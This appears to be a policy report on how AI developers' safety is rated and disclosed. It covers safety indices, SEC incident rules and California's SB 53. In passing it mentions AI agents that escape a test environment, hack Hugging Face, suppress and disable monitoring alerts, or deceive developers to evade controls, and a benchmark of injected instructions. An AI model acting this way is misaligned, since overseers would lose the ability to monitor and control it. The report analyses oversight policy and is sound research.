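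Persuasive wording helps a developer less on a test than on a questionnaire, but tests also disagree with one another. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran three safety tests for AI agents on the same 18 models, all released in 2024 or 2025, and the tests ranked the models differently. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. R-Judge tests whether it can sort records of agents' behaviour into safe and unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe. AgentHarm gives credit for any harmful task left unfinished, so a weak model may look safe partly because it can't complete the tasks.

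A careless scoring rule can also reward a model that makes no judgement at all. R-Judge's main score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A model that answers "unsafe" every time catches all the unsafe records, and its alarms are correct as often as records are unsafe. If that fraction is π, its score is

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

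Labeling every record in R-Judge unsafe would give an F1 score of 0.69 (1.054 / 1.527), because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Five of the 21 models that gave usable answers scored lower, although all five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

### Why the leader is also rated high risk

Sustainalytics, part of the financial research company Morningstar, gave Anthropic a High ESG Risk rating shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. The rating estimates how much ESG risk remains after a company's own efforts to manage it. In an invented example, a frontier AI developer has an exposure of 50 and manages 40% of it, while a maker of office software has an exposure of 20 and manages 10%. The developer is left with 30 and the software maker with 18, so the developer is riskier to own even though it manages its risks much more carefully.

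Lupu (2026), in *Sustainalytics*, names product governance, data privacy and cybersecurity, and business ethics as the main drivers of Anthropic's risk, and thinks business ethics may prove the most important. Much of this risk is unrelated to catastrophe. By Morningstar's estimate, about three fifths of Anthropic's computing commitments, or nearly $500 billion, involve suppliers with their own AI ambitions, such as Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Some of these companies also own shares in Anthropic, which creates conflicts of interest. Lupu finds Anthropic's disclosures on safety, privacy and cybersecurity meaningful but says it discloses less about such conflicts. Anthropic might therefore be able to improve its rating by explaining how it handles its suppliers, without making any model safer.

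Ranking first in a safety index also means only that a developer scored better than the others. In late 2025 the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter described Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the safest frontier model on the Center's dashboard of tests. A year later the Center published a statement that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. Both judgements can be true if no frontier developer is safe.

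An assessment from Oxford covers harm to society rather than to shareholders. In *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?*, Caldecott (2026) describes how he and Jakob Thomä compared Anthropic's business with 45 "Silicon Boundaries", points past which the harm from AI destabilising society would outweigh its benefits. The boundaries cover issues such as jobs, elections, mass surveillance and AI agents that escape oversight. Anthropic's business is directly relevant to 20 of them. It may ease the pressure on four and add to it on eight, and the evidence on the other eight is mixed. This assessment is closer to double materiality than anything Sustainalytics measures. But it gives every boundary equal weight, so a threat to independent publishing counts as much as a threat to human control.

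Caldecott credits Anthropic with letting two outside evaluators, METR and SecureBio, publish their findings without the company's approval, although Anthropic can require them to remove some details. Stelling and colleagues had scored all twelve frameworks 0% on a commitment not to interfere with outsiders' reports. A rater who reads only frameworks will miss good practices that a company describes elsewhere.

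### How far two raters agree

Five companies appear in both the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index and the study by Stelling and colleagues. A rank correlation measures how similarly two raters order the same companies, from 1 if the orders match to −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Company | Future of Life Institute | Rank | Stelling and colleagues | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
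|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 34% | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 33% | 2 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 20% | 4 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 21% | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 5 | 16% | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2. With n companies, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

which gives 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. ESG raters look quarrelsome by comparison, since their scores correlate at 0.54 on average, though that figure compares scores and not ranks.

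Five companies are far too few to support such a comparison. They can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those orders would give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so a correlation that high would occur by chance about 4% of the time. But the agreement comes largely from both raters putting Anthropic and OpenAI at the top. Among the other three companies, the correlation is only 0.5. The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, is closer in time to the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read. It ranked xAI narrowly ahead of Meta, and using its ranks lowers the correlation for all five companies to 0.7.

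Wang, Han and colleagues had the same problem with their tests. Among their first seven models, two safety measures had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between them, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

The two raters are not independent either. The Institute's own panel grades the safety-frameworks domain, but it uses indicators and evidence from SaferAI. If SaferAI overlooked something in a framework, the panel may well have overlooked it too. The transparency index, which has a different purpose, agrees less with these raters. It places DeepSeek in the same middle group as Anthropic, while the Institute's index gives DeepSeek a failing grade.

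### Meta or Google DeepMind?

The raters in the table disagree only about Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to their having read only frameworks, whereas other raters also count things like safety research, where Google DeepMind is strong. Meta's framework describes specific ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe and has more on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's framework leaves more to the company's discretion, for example by stating that safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary".

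Scope cannot be the whole explanation, because the Institute's panel also graded Google DeepMind higher on frameworks alone, giving it a C and Meta a C−. The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for tying its security measures to levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and found Meta's framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks.

Meta's overall lead over Google DeepMind is too small to mean much. Meta scores higher in three of the four groups of criteria, but Google DeepMind leads by seven percentage points in the fourth, risk treatment. If risk treatment counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter, Google DeepMind would lead overall by 21.2% to 21.1%. Differences in weights explain little of the disagreement between ESG raters, but they can easily change the order of two companies with nearly equal scores.

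### Raters with a stake

SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it scored, that of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The study discloses this. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and scored 90% for both its risk committee and its external audits. It may have scored well because it took good advice, or because people who knew the scoring criteria helped write its framework, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Kevin Klyman, a lead author of the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores. A colleague reviewed his contributions.

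Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of AI risks it had drawn up with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both develop models. Industry partners also helped choose which harms to test first. These partners presumably know which harms worry their customers, but a developer has an interest in which tests come first.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI as well as rating developers. It organised a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for the time being, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed that call. Its panel includes several prominent critics of the industry, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly and leave customers to add their own controls. The Institute's campaigning and its choice of reviewers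 give a developer that dislikes its grade an easy reason to dismiss it. Reviewers who worry about AI may still be right about it, however, and few people without strong views know the subject well enough to grade it.

### What developers did after publication

The best evidence that a rating changed anything comes from the transparency index. For the first edition, in 2023, the researchers relied on what companies had already published, and the average score was 37. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. Every company assessed in both years published new information, covering 16.6 of the 100 indicators on average. This information appeared in reports written for the index, so there is little doubt that the index prompted its release. Some of it was easy to give, such as a statement that a company had used no human labour to create its training data.

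In 2025 the average fell back to 41. Part of the drop came from new indicators and newly added companies, but some companies also stopped disclosing information. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published how much computing power and energy it used in training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points, to about half its previous level.

Developers have also followed some of the Future of Life Institute's advice. The Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) suggested that Anthropic publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done, and listed this among changes that would take modest effort. A year later, the Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI, of the nine companies, had a published policy. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that its survey is already affecting discussions inside the companies, and took the number of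 replies as a sign that they care. However, xAI stopped replying to the survey in 2026.

The scores do not show the industry responding to pressure. Of the eight companies in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, only Meta improved. The average score fell from 1.56 to 1.39, though some of this fall may come from changes in method, because the Institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

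### The weakened pledges

A promise to stop training or releasing models when they become too dangerous is the most demanding commitment a safety framework can contain. The July 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such promises. Anthropic now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival behaves differently. Google DeepMind has in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and the reviewers say Meta has also backed away from its own. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the reviewers, says in the Future of Life Institute's summary that companies now plan to release new systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

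Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that they support the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if other well-funded companies, including Chinese ones, stop at the same time and everyone can verify it. A company gives up very little by making that offer while no such agreement exists.

All four companies had been in the index since before the change, which hardly hurt their ratings. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ in December to B− in July, and its overall score fell by only 0.01. OpenAI's framework grade stayed at C+, while Google DeepMind's slipped from C+ to C. The panel gave Anthropic credit for detail, outside reviews and clear responsibilities, which evidently outweighed the loss of the pledge, so an executive who cared only about the grade would have had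 no reason to keep it.

The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create enough reputational pressure to offset the commercial rewards for cutting corners. The record so far suggests that such pressure can bring about easy changes, such as publishing a policy, but not difficult ones. MSCI's downgrades similarly led companies to improve their governance for a while, but little else. Without the grades, though, developers might have weakened their pledges sooner or further.

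### Telling cause from coincidence

The order of events fits four possible reasons Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy: the index, OpenAI's existing policy, demand from Anthropic's staff, or a law California had passed to protect whistleblowers at AI companies.

Public evidence often cannot show whether a company has kept its safety promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept the promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The average score was 53% overall but 17% for protecting the files that contain a trained model, where 11 companies scored zero. A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public documentation, so a company with excellent security would also score zero if it disclosed nothing. Even a high score did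 not show that the promise had changed what a company did. The study therefore recommends that companies report what they changed after making a commitment.

Internal records would be more direct evidence. If minutes showed that a developer had planned to release a model in March, read a poor rating and waited until its testers had finished in June, that would be strong evidence that the rating caused the delay. Comparing rated and unrated companies is less promising, because the index already includes nearly every leading developer, which leaves no similar companies for comparison.

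A rater could avoid this problem by comparing suggestions instead of companies. Stelling and colleagues suggested an improvement for each of their 65 criteria at each of the twelve companies, or 780 in all. A rater with a new list of that length could publish a random half and withhold the rest for a year. New laws and pressure from staff would affect both halves alike. If companies then adopted 12% of the published suggestions and 7% of the others, publication would have raised adoption by about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 9. The interval should really be wider, because one decision at a company can settle several suggestions at once. The experiment would provide little evidence about catastrophic risk unless the list included demanding suggestions, such as restoring a promise to pause, and the rater checked whether the company kept that promise.

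## The US cyber-incident rule and proposals for an AI version

AI developers choose how much to tell the groups that rate their safety. By contrast, since December 2023 the SEC has required companies listed in the United States to report serious computer break-ins within days. Some researchers want a similar rule for AI incidents. The cyber rule is still in force, but there is little evidence that it has made companies more secure. The AI version would mostly cover events that cost a developer money, and would miss many warning signs of a catastrophe.

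### What a company must report, and when

The SEC (2023) adopted the rule because it believed companies were still under-reporting cyber incidents, despite guidance it had issued in 2011 and 2018. The rule requires companies to report serious incidents promptly and to describe each year how they manage cyber risk.

The prompt reports go on Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce important events between their regular reports. The process has four steps.

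1. An incident occurs. The rule defines this as an unauthorised event, or a series of related ones, that "jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's systems or data. It covers systems the company uses but does not own, such as a cloud provider's.
2. The company decides, without unreasonable delay, whether the incident is material. If the consequences are uncertain, it has to weigh how likely they are against how large they would be.
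3. If the incident is material, the company has four business days to report it under a section of the form called Item 1.05.
4. The report describes the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact on the company. The company must amend the report when it learns more.

The four business days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. If a company finds an intruder on a Monday and decides on the Friday of the following week that the incident is material, it has until the Thursday after that to disclose it, 17 days after the discovery.

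A company can delay its report only if the US Attorney General determines that immediate disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. To request a delay, the company must give the FBI or another agency details of the incident, often while still working out what happened.

Item 106 of the SEC's disclosure rules requires companies to describe in their annual reports their processes, "if any", for managing cyber risks, how their boards oversee those risks and what role their managers play. They must also say whether such risks have materially affected the business or are likely to. A company with poor security can comply fully by describing its security accurately.

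### Few reports and little evidence on security

ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules* counts 80 Form 8-K reports of cyber incidents from 54 companies between December 2023 and early 2025. Only 26 were filed under Item 1.05. Companies can also report an incident under Item 8.01, a voluntary category for anything they think investors might want to know.

The split between the two categories reflects legal advice more than security. Some companies filed under Item 1.05 while saying they expected no material effect, and in May 2024 a senior SEC official reminded them that the item was only for material incidents. Reports under Item 8.01 then rose to about 50, while those under Item 1.05 fell by more than half in 2025, according to SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from five banking and securities trade groups that want the SEC to repeal the rule. Someone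 who counted only Item 1.05 reports might think serious break-ins had become much rarer.

The trade groups also complain that companies' yearly descriptions have become similar. The descriptions list much the same committees, frameworks and reporting lines, which give investors little help in judging which company is more secure. SEC staff seem to have found gaps in the first round too. Davis Polk's *Your 2025 Form 10-K roadmap* says the staff asked companies about the expertise of the people in charge of security and whether cyber risks had materially affected the business.

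Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, judge the rule more favourably. They say it "seems to have worked", because companies now report incidents faster and in ways that are easier to compare, and appear to spend more on cybersecurity. But they give no figures on whether break-ins became rarer or less damaging. Such figures would be hard to produce, because private companies do not file Form 8-K and so the reports filed with the SEC offer no comparison group. The mine-safety study could compare listed and private owners because government inspectors recorded accidents at both.

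The critics provide some indirect evidence that the rule has affected conduct. SIFMA and the other groups suspect that companies have adopted internal processes to match Item 106 and to resemble their peers. SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda said in January 2026 that such requirements were "likely shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices", according to Katten's *SEC Commissioner Uyeda Describes Various Areas for Disclosure Reform*. Both mean this as a criticism, but advocates of using disclosure to restrain companies would welcome such changes. It is less clear that the new practices stop intruders, since a company can create a cyber committee to match its rivals without strengthening its passwords.

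Share prices are unlikely to settle the question soon. Suppose a company's share price typically varies by 5 percentage points, for unrelated reasons, over the few days around a report. With 26 reports, the average reaction would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. An average fall of 0.7%, like the one after mine-safety notices, would be far too small to detect.

The rule may also do some harm. The trade groups say that criminals have threatened to report victims to the SEC unless they pay a ransom, and that a public report can attract other attackers before the company has fixed the weakness. These groups have an interest in repeal, but the danger is plausible. Unlike a report on a mine's missing guardrail, a report on an open security hole might help someone cause harm.

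### Weaker enforcement, but no repeal yet

In October 2024 four technology companies (Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast) paid about $7 million in total to settle SEC charges that they had misled investors about cyber incidents. Commissioners Uyeda and Hester Peirce dissented, as they had when the SEC adopted the rule, according to Israel Desks' *December Edition 2025* (2025). In November 2025 the SEC dropped its best-known cyber case, against the software company SolarWinds. Vaquill AI's *SEC Cyber Disclosure Enforcement Update* reports that the agency listed no new cyber-disclosure cases in its fiscal 2025 results. A company deciding in 2026 whether an incident is material therefore has less reason to fear the SEC than in 2024, although its shareholders can still sue.

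The SEC had apparently not proposed to repeal or narrow either part of the rule by early December 2026, though it still could. Banking groups petitioned it in 2025 to withdraw Item 1.05, and Consumer Reports and other consumer groups commented on the petition. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, opened a review of Regulation S-K, the set of disclosure rules that contains Item 106, to limit disclosures to material information (Atkins, in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). In May the agency proposed to rescind its suspended climate rule, and on 13 November it proposed to simplify reporting on executive pay, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

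### An AI version of the rule

Strauss and colleagues at the Social Science Research Council propose copying both parts of the cyber rule by adding an item for material AI incidents to Form 8-K and a section on AI to the annual report.

They define an AI incident as a development that arises from the use of AI and meaningfully affects the business. Their examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service and an error that requires the company to compensate customers. They also want the SEC to publish guidance on which events are likely to be material, including major changes to a model's safety guardrails. Companies would watch for warning signs, such as a jump in the rate at which users get past a model's safeguards, but a warning sign alone would not trigger a report.

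In the annual section, a frontier developer would explain how it tests and monitors its models, releases changes and responds when something goes wrong. It would name who is accountable and describe its dependence on particular suppliers of chips or computing power. This section would cover more of what matters for catastrophic risk than the incident reports would, but it could turn into standard wording, as disclosures under Item 106 seem to have done.

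The proposal rests partly on a study of 7,856 AI-related Form 8-K reports that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Most concerned business deals or financial results, and risks rarely featured. Of the reports an AI model could read, it classified about two thirds as positive in tone. Large technology companies filed very few, with 14 from Amazon and nine from Alphabet. Strauss and colleagues argue that a compulsory annual section would reveal much more, because the largest companies have an outsized influence on the AI market.

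When Strauss and colleagues wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private, so neither would have had to report anything. They would therefore reverse parts of the JOBS Act, a 2012 law that made it easier for large companies to stay private. One option is to require a company to start reporting publicly once it has raised $1 billion privately. OpenAI's latest target for a single funding round was 20 times that amount. Anthropic has since listed its shares, so the change now matters mainly for OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, called a listing "ill-advised" in September (Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*).

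Partnership on AI's draft recommendations would be voluntary. A developer that followed them would use its existing reports to describe AI's impacts, risks and opportunities, including how its board oversees AI. This is practical, since 96% of the world's 250 largest companies already report on sustainability. But a developer that wanted to hide an embarrassing incident could ignore the recommendations, or follow a standard that covers only financial effects.

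### Three events at a frontier developer

Imagine a listed developer worth $1.5 trillion, with revenue of $5 billion a month, that has three bad weeks.

In the first week, a software fault shuts down the developer's models for three days. If revenue stops completely, the developer loses about $500 million, a tenth of the month's revenue, and some business customers may leave for good. The cyber rule does not apply because nobody broke in. Under the proposal from Strauss and colleagues, the developer would probably have to report the outage within days. Investors and customers could use the report, but it would have little bearing on catastrophic risk.

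In the second week, a model under test escapes its restricted environment and enters the developer's main network. Staff shut it down, and the company loses no money. The escape could well count as a cyber incident, since it was unauthorised and put the company's systems at risk. But the developer must report it only if it is material. Suppose the escape reveals a flaw that adds a one in a thousand chance of a disaster that would make the company's shares worthless and do $20 trillion of damage to everyone else. The expected loss to shareholders is $1.5 billion, or 0.1% of the company's value, which its lawyers could reasonably call immaterial. The expected damage to other people is $20 billion, but this does not count towards materiality.

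The proposed AI item probably wouldn't cover the escape either, because it requires an effect on the business. A developer that markets itself as unusually careful might still decide to disclose it if it thought the news would drive customers away. Repeated escapes might also qualify under the cyber rule as a "series of related" events that are material together. The trade groups want the SEC to delete that phrase and to require actual harm instead of jeopardy, which would make it easier to leave out escapes that did no damage.

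In the third week, the developer's own testers find that an unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon. The cyber rule does not apply, since nothing unauthorised has happened. The AI item would not apply either, unless the finding affected the business. Strauss and colleagues chose this limit because they want reporting to depend on consequences for a company, not on what they call an abstract AI capability.

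Whether the developer has to tell investors could depend, perversely, on what it does next. If it shelves a model that would have earned $1 billion a month, the lost revenue may be material, and the developer may have to disclose it. If it releases the model anyway, it has no immediate loss to report. It would still have to avoid misleading investors about the danger, but a general warning that its models might be misused could be enough.

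| Event | Existing cyber rule | Proposed AI item | Partnership on AI's advice | Who could use the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day outage | No, unless an intruder caused it | Probably yes | Voluntary, under any of the main standards | Investors and customers |
| Escape without financial loss | Probably not | Probably not | Voluntary, and clearest under standards that cover harm to others | Regulators, safety researchers and other developers |
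| Biological weapons finding | No | Not unless it affects the business | Voluntary, and clearest under standards that cover harm to others | Biosecurity officials and companies that make DNA to order |

Most of the people who could act on the last two reports are not investors. A company that makes DNA to order, for example, could screen its customers more carefully if it knew what kind of help the model gave. But publishing the same details on Form 8-K might show a would-be attacker which model to steal. A confidential report to a government agency would avoid that problem. Congress chose this approach in a 2022 law that will require companies to report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure to the government's cybersecurity agency within 72 hours. Some state and EU laws also require AI developers to report certain incidents to governments.

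### Should investor rules stay with investor matters?

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins opposes even a modest version of AI reporting. In December 2025, the agency's Investor Advisory Committee considered recommending that companies define what they mean by AI, say how they use it and explain how their boards oversee it. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) reports that Atkins rebuffed the idea the same day. He told the committee that companies must already disclose AI's effects if they are material, and that the SEC should not write detailed requirements for every "new thing" that affects a business. Another commissioner, Caroline Crenshaw, called the recommendation "very helpful".

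The SEC (2026) went further when it proposed to rescind the climate rule, saying that disclosure duties should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior". It also argued that the rule went well beyond the concerns of securities law, according to Green Building Law Update's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). An AI rule designed to make developers more careful would fail the first test because its purpose would be to change corporate behavior. Its supporters would have to defend it as information for investors and treat any gain in safety as a side effect.

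The SEC's view is defensible because investors can overlook important facts buried among unimportant ones, and a financial regulator is poorly placed to judge a test for biological weapons. Even the main advocates of AI reporting accept part of this argument. In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) say that corporate filings should present AI as a commercial technology driven by competition, not as a potential runaway superintelligence. A year later, Anthropic's prospectus included both accounts, because a company that thinks its product might cause a catastrophe can hardly treat that possibility as irrelevant to its business.

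The best counterexample is the mine-safety rule, which reduced serious injuries without any materiality threshold. But Congress wrote that rule into law only after a disaster. The SEC's current leaders seem very unlikely to adopt anything similar for AI on their own, so a duty to tell investors about escapes or dangerous capabilities would probably also have to come from Congress.

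## Laws that make AI developers publish their safety practices

Congress has not required AI developers to tell investors about escapes or dangerous capabilities. But since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to report on catastrophic risk to the public and to a state agency. New York's similar law starts on 1 January 2027, and the European Union applies its own duties through a code of practice. These rules do not depend on investors reacting. California can also fine a developer for breaking its own published promises, though the largest fine for one violation equals about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

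### California, New York and the EU

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law known as SB 53, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties and all of its fines apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside testers and protects unreleased models from theft. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results.

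New York enacted the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, subject to an amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul had negotiated as a condition of her approval, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The amendment brought the act close to California's law, but the two differ in who can update the rules, which may matter later. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's regulators can write detailed rules themselves, while California's agencies can only recommend changes to the legislature.

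The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it meets binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Developers that don't sign must satisfy the Act in some other way. The code's safety chapter applies to models that may pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Most leading Western developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

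| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes. Duties began in August 2025 and the power to fine in August 2026 |
| Public documents | Framework and a report on each new model | Framework and a report on each new model | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
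| Confidential documents | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | Full framework, model reports and incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on safety risks | No protection of its own | General EU whistleblower law |
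| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois passed a third state law in mid-2026, based on the other two but with additional requirements, according to KPMG (2026).

### Danger to the public

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage, so an accident that wiped $100 billion off a developer's shares and harmed nobody else would fall outside this definition, even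 though it would be highly material under securities law.

In the biological weapons example from the discussion of SEC reporting, a developer's testers find that a new model could help build such a weapon. Under these laws, the developer must publish a summary of that assessment when it releases the model. If its own staff use the model first, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. Releasing or using the model therefore triggers disclosure, the reverse of the result under securities law.

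The rule on incidents is much narrower. A developer must report four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the files that contain the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

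So a developer would not have to report the theft of even its most dangerous model until somebody was hurt. The EU code is stricter and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

The list helps explain why California did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, since nobody was hurt and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it a month after the attack.

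The fourth category might fit a later discovery better. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI also filed an incident report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

### What the state keeps confidential

The exemption covers incident reports, assessments of risks from internal use, and reports from employees. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the first two, must publish a yearly summary of incidents with the companies' names removed. There are good reasons to withhold details, since an account of how a model escaped could help an attacker. But an anonymous summary will not let developers compare themselves with named rivals, which American factories did once their carbon figures became public.

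A confidential report can still work if the agency that receives it has the staff and the legal power to respond. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The law does not give the Office the power to stop a developer from releasing a model.

For most other information, California relies on employees. The law forbids developers to punish employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give those who use it monthly updates. But the law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A researcher who trains models and notices something alarming may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower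 law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow definition to late amendments. The same amendments removed protection for contractors, who do a lot of model testing.

### Sixteen minutes of revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026. At that pace, California's maximum fine of $1 million is about 0.003% of a year's revenue, and New York's $3 million for a repeat violation is about 0.009%. In the worked example on divestment, releasing a model three months early brought in $3 billion. A developer that had promised to wait could release early, pay the California fine and keep 99.97% of the $3 billion.

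California's fine applies to each violation, and one bad decision might produce several violations. For breaches of the AI Act, the EU could fine Anthropic up to 3% of its previous year's revenue. That revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, so a fine in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million. If the EU used Anthropic's 2026 revenue pace instead, California would have to prove nearly a thousand violations to match the maximum.

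According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 set the maximum penalty at $10 million, which is still less than three hours of revenue.

### The first eleven months

Much of what SB 53 requires developers to publish was already public. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve developers with published frameworks in December 2025, just before the law took effect. The law's main addition was to make the largest developers' frameworks binding.

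The first prominent allegation of a breach came in February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act on their own for long periods. No developer appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53.

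It is hard to say how much the lack of penalties reflects good behaviour. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the attorney general must rely on press reports, tips and suspicion. Nobody has a duty to inspect AI developers as the government inspects mines. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement the law, is more sympathetic, regarding SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules and calling it a critical first step. But it too says that California must strengthen outside assessment and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives developers' reports.

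### Does punishing broken promises discourage promises?

Penalizing companies for breaking promises may encourage them to make fewer, such as by never promising to pause. SB 53 allows this because it requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each of the ten topics but sets almost no minimum standard. The EU code requires more. METR quotes a provision under which signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

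The timing of the retreat from pause commitments only partly fits the worry. Just before SB 53 took effect, METR found that eight of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting development and nine had conditions for halting a release. Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, the law's second month, but OpenAI had added its exception for rivals' behaviour in April 2025, before SB 53 passed. Anthropic's stated reason was competition, which would have pushed it the same way without any law.

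A better test would compare developers above the $500 million threshold with those below it, such as the coding company Magic. If only the larger developers had become vaguer, the law would be a more plausible cause. But the larger developers also compete hardest at the frontier, and a dozen companies are too few to separate the effect of the law from that of competition.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Separating the two lets a company make cautious promises in the legal document and more ambitious ones elsewhere. SB 53 may still cover the voluntary document, because the law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages that risk.

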